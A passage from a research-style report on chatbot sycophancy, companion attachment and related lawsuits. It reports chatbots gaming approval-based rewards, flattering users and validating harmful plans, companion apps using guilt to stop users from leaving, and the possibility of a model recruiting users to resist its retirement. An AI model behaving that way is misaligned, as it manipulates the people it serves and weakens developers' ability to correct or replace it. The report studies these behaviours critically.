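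The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them. Hearts are rare, so this was a rise from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%. The helpfulness score of the version with the most weight fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Both versions wrote more cheerfully, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

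The version with the most weight on hearts also began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in several replies in a row. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Saying goodbye could therefore earn more hearts without serving users better or needing to change them.

Meta noticed this, and the less strongly trained version showed no such repetition. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar case with Meta's chatbot characters. A preference model trained on user traffic strongly favoured the twelfth version's replies, but people engaged less deeply with that version than with the one before. The team then limited how far it optimised against the preference model, and engagement rose again. Live tests can therefore catch a chatbot that has become better at scoring well on the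 preference model than at pleasing users. They are less likely to catch one that increases engagement in ways that are bad for users, because they measure engagement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated chatbot uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported some users' delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

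OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the ratings contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about user feedback than Meta's experiment.

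Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally produced good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The live trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If training makes a chatbot better at winning approval, that will look like an improvement in a test of whether users approve. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight.

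By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This partly supports the low-stakes premise, since the developer noticed the failure and reversed it within a week. But the flattery was conspicuous and appeared for many users at once, and a model that flattered only the most receptive 2% would have produced fewer complaints.

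OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its launch even when users liked it. It also acknowledged that people were relying on ChatGPT for personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

People may also approve of less obvious influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They flagged those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, or to judge or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

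Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret. So ratings can reflect harms that users have noticed, but they tend not to reflect the harm of false beliefs, because users think those beliefs are true.

These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The researchers therefore also tested a preference model on 360 artificial conversations written to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The preference model neither favoured such replies, as users seemed to, nor reliably penalised them.

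### Side effects, selection and plans

There are three ways in which a chatbot's replies can come to influence people, and the evidence for each is different.

A chatbot can influence its users as a side effect, even if nothing in training or in the model favoured that influence. The evidence for this is strong, and includes the advice people followed in the British trial and Kevin Roose's decision to stop endorsing Bing.

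Training can also reinforce replies that influence people in ways that raise the reward, even if the model does not predict that influence. Meta's experiment is good evidence that training on reactions selects for replies that attract reactions, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. But it did not measure changes in users' beliefs or preferences. Only the study by Williams and colleagues shows training selecting for replies that change what users do, and its users were simulated.

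Finally, a model might plan its influence by predicting how a reader would respond to several replies and choosing one for its effect. Williams and colleagues looked for such planning by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning sometimes described manipulating a gameable user, usually for the user's supposed benefit. This is not conclusive evidence of planning, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training had also distorted the reasoning so that it nearly always justified whatever had earned a reward.

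Tests of other models do not settle the question either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found the highest rates of manipulation only when prompts explicitly permitted it, and the most manipulative model on one task was not necessarily the most manipulative on another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether they work. Even frequent use would not prove that a model planned to manipulate, since it can reproduce manipulative language from its training data.

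The full oracle argument has three premises: a system's answers change what people do, the system can predict which changes each answer will cause, and something in its goals or training favours some of those changes. Only planned influence meets all three. Influence that is a side effect meets only the first. Influence selected by training meets the first and third, and trial and error partly replaces the foresight that the second requires.

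But trial and error can reinforce only replies that the model has produced and people have rewarded. It can readily teach a chatbot to flatter. It is much less likely to teach one to find the single sentence that persuades its supervisors to release it, because that sentence would have to succeed before training could reinforce it. This limit is not absolute, because habits can spread beyond the cases in which a model learned them, as Williams and colleagues found across their settings. The evidence from chatbots therefore supports the claim that training can favour influence over users, but gives little support to the claim that today's chatbots scheme to achieve it.

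### The developers' reply

User approval is useful evidence of how well a chatbot is working. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored users' reactions would miss many ordinary failures. Companies also combine approval with other rewards, such as those for accuracy and safety, and can change the balance when a model becomes too agreeable.

Users also provide some check on sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas or compared its answers with those of other chatbots, and then asked it to be more critical, though others wanted the affirmation.

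Current measurements are the best support for the developers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and used an AI grader to count the replies that agreed when they should not have. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with some Claude models among the lowest. Developers can evidently make a chatbot that rarely agrees inappropriately, at least in its reply to a single message, so training on human feedback does not make sycophancy inevitable.

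Putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised every model's rate of inappropriate agreement, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Models also agreed inappropriately 34% of the time on average when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to it. The users and their profiles were invented, so these figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but they suggest that models are least likely to correct users who do not want to be corrected.

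## What weeks of flattering or companionable conversation do to users

Someone who confides in a chatbot may return to it for weeks or months, so an experiment on one conversation measures only the beginning of the chatbot's influence. Since 2025, several research teams have followed people who talked for three or four weeks to chatbots that agreed with them, acted like friends or did neither.

### From an easy listener to a new standard

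Suppose a nurse named Ana asks a chatbot to help her word an email to a difficult colleague. She mentions that the colleague upset her, and the chatbot replies that anyone would have felt hurt. She feels understood without having to explain much, so she goes back the next evening. Over the following weeks she tells it more about her life and starts to feel sad when she closes the chat. Talking to her husband begins to seem like hard work, because he wants to hear the background before he sympathises and sometimes takes the colleague's side.

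Ana's story follows a mechanism that researchers have proposed in parts: easy understanding, then return visits, disclosure, attachment and finally a changed standard for other people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe the start in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, arguing that people often come across emotional support while using a general-purpose chatbot for a task, much as friendships at work grow out of shared projects. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) propose the last step, in which effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more of friends and family.

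The evidence is strongest for the link between agreeable replies and feeling understood. Trials have also measured disclosure, attachment and satisfaction with other people. But because they varied the chatbot or the topic rather than disclosure or attachment, they can't show that confiding in a chatbot causes attachment to it, or that attachment changes what people expect from others.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the first step in two experiments. In the first, 228 Americans said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 other people discussed a problem with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They rated the agreeable one higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.73), but no higher on useful information.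 The agreeable chatbot therefore gave people the kinds of support that those in the first experiment had mainly wanted from someone close to them.

Convenience is another reason users return to chatbots. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries from 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. All 24 mentioned convenience, and many valued being able to talk when no person was available.

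### One flattering conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people in a dispute. They first gave 11 chatbot models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

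The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour was about half a point lower, a reduction of 10%. The reductions were larger in the imagined disputes, at 28% and 21%, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does and are harder to sway. In letters to the other person, half of the participants in the sycophantic condition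 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although it had mostly repeated their own view and was less likely to mention the other person's. People trusted the source less when the researchers labelled the same replies as coming from an AI rather than a human, but the flattery affected them just as much.

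The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a chatbot that endorsed the user's actions with one that disapproved of them, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as the comparison. They found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues' results would suggest otherwise, though the two teams measured different outcomes. The main harm to the man who asked a chatbot about his quarrel with his sister may therefore be that he misses the push to apologise that a franker adviser would have given him.

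### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about things like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where users might be making a mistake, so that agreeing with them could do harm.

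By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Its preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, however, or feel less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by other people than by their chatbot, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. A smaller gap went with lower satisfaction, which fits the idea that users' standard had changed. The evidence for this link with satisfaction is correlational, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's style and not the size of the gap.

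A difference of a fifth of a point after three weeks is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow, level off or fade. Because the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, it is also unclear whether the flattered users were less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot. But the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, so they are harder to dismiss as a problem only for vulnerable people.

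A shorter experiment suggests how the standard might begin to shift. After a single conversation with a chatbot, 592 people predicted how a talk about the same problem with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

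Another 500 people had three unlabelled conversations of three turns each, one with each style of chatbot, and then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality would therefore not protect most users from flattery, though some might have tired of the agreement in longer conversations.

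### Assigned chats and chosen hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose. They measured participants' loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that people struggle to control).

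The researchers found no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so this does not rule out an effect of chatbot use itself.

Participants could also talk for longer than the trial required, and those who did had worse outcomes in every group, including more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers randomised the kind of conversation but not its length, so this result doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Suppose a participant breaks up with her partner in the second week. She then talks to the chatbot for an extra hour each night, and by the fourth week she is lonelier than when the trial began. The break-up explains both changes. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the break-up came later.

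Researchers have to assign the amount of use to find out whether it matters. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about people who choose to spend hours a day with a companion.

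Shi and colleagues used the data from the trial with OpenAI to examine whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After 28 days of conversations lasting about five minutes, preference for humans fell 10.3% and preference for AI rose 11.6% in the group given personal topics. The group that chose its own topics changed less, and the group given non-personal topics hardly changed at all. So routine conversations may change whom people want to confide in before measurably affecting loneliness. But participants reported only a preference, so they may still have called a friend when something went wrong.

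### Less enjoyment, more attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of a chatbot's warmth. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes every weekday to a version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and took a survey a month later.

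The researchers controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship by changing its internal activity as it wrote. They found a direction *v* in that activity that corresponded to behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. They then replaced each relevant internal state *h* with

*h* + λ*v*,

where λ ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly). This works more like adjusting a dose than writing an instruction, and users can't easily talk the model out of it. By the researchers' estimate, the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their model at λ = 0.28.

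At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Companies that train models on people's immediate reactions will therefore tend to overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly chatbot in the long run.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Across the month, people who had the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and 2.5 points more comfort disclosing personal information. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, and the most intense ones put some people off.

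Discussing emotional matters instead of politics also raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking personality. This suggests that making a chatbot less warm would not prevent reliance if people still brought it their troubles. The difference in disclosure between the two topics grew from about 4 points to 9 over the month, which fits the proposed link between return visits and disclosure. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on how much people liked it.

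Users' feeling of being understood by the chatbot declined over the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' trial but rose over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. This may be because the first trial studied friendliness and the second studied agreement, but neither trial establishes that. Kirk and colleagues also found that four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

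### Companions that relieve loneliness

Some experiments do find benefits. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, describe earlier work in which talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week eased people's loneliness, largely because they felt heard. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a similar finding for Replika, an app marketed as a friend who always listens. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes the relief as temporary. It adds that structured mental-health programmes using chatbots have reduced anxiety, especially among lonelier users and those with little social support.

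These findings are compatible with the trials that showed no lasting benefit. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are at the end of the month. That relief still has some value for a person who has nobody to call late at night.

Relief and dependence can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes companion users whom researchers call "satisfied dependents" because they report less loneliness than others but more problematic use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. As with heavy use in Fang and colleagues' trial, though, this doesn't establish that the companionship is the cause.

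In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, leaving out pure role-play. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging or deferring important judgements to the chatbot, in 63.2% of the histories, and visible harm to the user or the user's relationships in 10.5% (12 histories). People who donate their chats may differ from other users, and transcripts may not show harm that happens outside the chat. But most of the histories with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm, so those signs are better treated as warnings of possible harm than as evidence that it has occurred.

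Questionnaires may also miss what users mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 called themselves dependent on chatbots but did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly described using chatbots constantly and handing over tasks, and worried about losing their own abilities. A low score for emotional dependence therefore does not mean a user feels free to stop.

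### When users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users want to leave but the company often earns more if they stay. They had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times to some of the most-downloaded companion apps, each time after exchanging four pairs of messages. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with one of six emotional tactics, such as appealing to guilt ("You're leaving already?") or arousing curiosity by offering to show a selfie.

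Users do not always say goodbye before they leave. In 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a companion app for well-being, 11.5% included a goodbye. If users of the popular apps said goodbye equally often, about 4% of their conversations would contain one of these tactics. But goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest, so the most engaged users would encounter the tactics several times as often.

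The researchers then tested the effect in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Emotional replies increased what people did after saying goodbye, such as writing more messages, by up to 14 times compared with ordinary farewells. The multiple is so large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. But the experiments measured actions rather than feelings or intentions, and the text directly led people who had decided to leave to stay.

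Some people stayed out of curiosity, and others replied because they were angry at the attempt to keep them there, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. The study does not establish whether companies designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

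### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment can also lead people to act on a model's behalf. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had withdrawn in April. Many users protested, and a campaign formed under the hashtag #keep4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and described crying all morning.

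OpenAI relented and restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). But in early 2026 the company announced that in February it would end access to GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets other software use its models.

Attachment was only one reason for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of personal attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other objections were ordinary ones for customers to have when a company discontinues a product. Some users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Many also thought GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable.

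Users have grieved for other chatbots too, and people can miss a chatbot even if it doesn't seek protection. De Freitas and colleagues mention reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play, and Nguyen and colleagues describe similar distress when the companion app Soulmate closed.

The campaign still matters for the low-stakes premise, which assumes that developers can correct or replace a faulty model. Users' affection for GPT-4o made it harder for OpenAI to replace and delayed its replacement by some months, but did not prevent it. If users love a model for a fault such as flattery, the people most affected may be the ones who most want to keep the model.

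To recruit defenders, a model would have to write replies that led users to protect it, for example by telling them about its retirement and asking them to protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence users to oppose its removal. That could happen as a side effect of warm replies, without any request from the model. The studies of the campaign examined users' public posts, not what GPT-4o had written to them beforehand, so they provide no evidence that it recruited anyone.

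The closest cases to a chatbot recruiting users to campaign for it are weak evidence. The Bing chatbot's appeal to Seth Lazar for support failed. Companion chatbots beg users to stay and keep talking, but not to campaign for them. A transcript in which GPT-4o asked to be saved would prove little if the user had first asked how it felt about being switched off, since a model trained to be agreeable would probably give the answer the user seemed to expect. Researchers could test for recruitment by having simulated users mention that a model is being retired, without asking the chatbot's opinion, and varying whether that model is the chatbot itself or a competitor's. If the chatbot called for protests much more often when it was the one being retired, that would be real evidence of recruitment.

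## Companion chatbots, deaths and crimes: what has been established

Experiments on flattering or friendly chatbots have measured small average changes in volunteers over a few weeks. Prosecutors and bereaved parents have instead brought courts long transcripts from individual users who later killed themselves or attacked someone. There is often little doubt about what the chatbot wrote, but it is hard to establish whether the user would have done the same without it.

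*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets and attorneys general's publications, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Most of the cases that could have led to such a finding had settled or barely begun, so the lack of one is little evidence of whether chatbots have caused deaths.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

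On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making a threat to kill and to carrying an offensive weapon. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and five more on licence, with the custody to begin in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital.

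At the start of that December, Chail had created a companion called Sarai on the Replika app. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. When he wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "That's very wise", and later told him he would be able to do it.

Chail was lonely and depressed, and he believed that he and Sarai would be together after his death. But he also wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre of Indians by British troops, a motive that did not come from Replika. Before he created Sarai, he had tried to get close to the royal family by applying to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards. The judge concluded that Chail had become psychotic, but that he had thought about killing, and acted on those thoughts, before the psychosis began.

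Because Chail had admitted the offences, the judge had to decide how much Chail was to blame and whether to send him to a hospital or a prison, but not whether the attack would have happened without Replika. Chail had formed his plan before he began talking to the chatbot, so it was not the source of the plan. It may still have strengthened his resolve in the three weeks before the attack, when almost any person he told would have argued with him or called the police.

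### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, identified in the case title only as S.R.S. III. The fullest official account is *Order* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. A judge ruling on such requests has to take the plaintiff's factual claims as true. The order's account of the boy's life and death is therefore Garcia's allegation, which no court ever tested.

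Garcia alleged that her son downloaded the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them, Daenerys Targaryen, exchanged declarations of love with him and asked him to ignore romantic interest from other women. Some conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without the character. He spent more time alone in his room, left the basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

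In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised the character that he would "come home" to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide that day.

Neither of them mentioned death in that exchange. On their own, those lines could be taken for a scene from a romance, and a filter for words about self-harm would probably miss them. If the reply encouraged him, that was because of what "home" had come to mean to him over ten months. Garcia also cited earlier remarks by the characters about suicide, so the company may have had clearer warnings.

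In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Claims against Google also survived, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app and knew of the dangers. The judge did not find that the chatbot had caused the death, which Garcia would have had to prove later.

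She never had to, because the parties settled. On 7 January 2026 they told the court that they had agreed in principle. Law360's docket page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, describes the agreement as covering suits over several young users, including two teenagers who had died by suicide. On 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed the Florida case "with prejudice", which means that they cannot bring it again. Moen found that three other family suits against the company ended in the same way, and that the docket does not include the Garcia settlement terms. No court ruled on the merits. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a public trial about a dead child would hurt it whatever the verdict, so the settlement is weak evidence about what caused the deaths.

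### The sale of the conversations

Three days before that dismissal, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) dates the petition to 12 October and the court's approval of bidding rules to 4 November.

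The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason Character.ai filed for bankruptcy. The company also cited operational problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*), and it had struggled to earn revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in 2024.

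The assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy include users' private conversations. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* counts 41 states and the District of Columbia among those asking the bankruptcy court to protect these conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, called for a pause in the sale, with the auction due on 1 December. He quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

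The chatbot could not keep that promise. A user who believed it might still have told the chatbot something they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and the company would then have had a record of it. This harm is minor compared with a death, but it is much easier to trace from text to belief to action.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his suicidal thoughts. They say the chatbot gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that he told it he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family might find it and stop him, and that it urged him not to leave one.

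The parents also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If the second figure is right, the company had an automatic record of the danger but did not end the conversations or alert anyone.

OpenAI denied in its formal answer, in November 2025, that it had caused the death. It gave several grounds:

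- ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times.
- He had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it that he had reached out to people around him without getting a response.
- He had broken the terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid them to get around safety measures.

OpenAI added that the complaint quoted selectively from the conversations, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

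Both sides' counts can be correct. A reply that urges a boy to call a crisis line may also mention suicide, so some of the referrals could be among the 1,275 mentions. A chatbot could also recommend a crisis line one day and help with a suicide note the next. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as Microsoft had concluded about Bing two years earlier. That acknowledgment concerns the product in general and does not establish what happened in this case.

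### Why one death is so hard to attribute

To show that a chatbot caused a death, a plaintiff has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had written something else, or if the person had never used it. Nobody can observe that alternative. An experiment on sycophancy can estimate it with a control group, but there is no control group for a single death such as Adam Raine's.

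Courts have met this difficulty before, in cases about drugs and chemicals. There, experts sometimes estimate the probability that a product caused a particular person's illness from the relative risk *RR*, which is the risk among people exposed to it divided by the risk among otherwise similar people who were not:

probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 depressed teenagers would die by suicide in a year without a certain chatbot, and 15 with it. The relative risk is 1.5, and the chance that the chatbot caused any one of the 15 deaths is a third. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so on these statistics alone every family would lose, even though the chatbot had caused five deaths in every 100,000 users. This calculation assumes that the chatbot only adds deaths and does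 not bring forward any that would have happened later in the year. Nobody knows the relative risk for any real chatbot, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to measure it directly.

Plaintiffs therefore rely on the details of the case, especially the transcript. But a transcript records only one influence on a person. S.R.S. III also had a therapist, parents, a school and a diagnosis. The app may have caused some of his troubles at home, as Garcia alleged, and others may have been reasons he used it. Plaintiffs and companies also choose which lines to quote.

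A user's earlier mental illness makes it more plausible that the harm would have happened without the chatbot, but does not prove it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness could have produced delusions without any chatbot, but it could also have made him especially vulnerable to agreeable replies. Injury law generally does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually fragile, but the victim still has to prove that the defendant's conduct made a difference.

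The law also distinguishes encouraging someone from failing to help them. A passer-by who ignores a stranger's despair usually breaks no law. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty. Garcia could not rely on the duty that a hospital owes a patient in its custody, but the judge accepted a broader duty because the companies, by releasing the app, had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

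OpenAI relies on the same distinction in a case where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. That defence would be harder to make in Raine if OpenAI's software did flag hundreds of messages.

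Courts have sometimes found that one person's words caused another's suicide. In Commonwealth v. Carter, a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter over the death of her boyfriend, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. She had sent him many messages urging him to kill himself. He began an attempt and stopped of his own accord, but she then told him over the phone to go back. The judge based the conviction on that instruction rather than on the earlier messages, because the boyfriend had stopped the attempt on his own. Few chatbot cases are likely to include such a direct instruction at such a critical moment.

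An inquiry that does not have to assign blame can go further in identifying contributing factors. In 2022 a coroner in London concluded that a 14-year-old girl had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". The content was social-media posts, some of which an algorithm had selected for her. The coroner did not have to decide whether the depression or the posts mattered more, or whether she would have lived without the posts. No comparable finding exists in the Chail, Garcia or Raine cases.

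### A defective design or harmful words

Under American law, the maker of a water heater that explodes because of a design fault can be liable even if the maker was not careless. Courts have mostly refused to apply this rule, called strict liability, to words and ideas. The order in Garcia cites failed suits over *Dungeons & Dragons* and over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, gives publishers a further defence.

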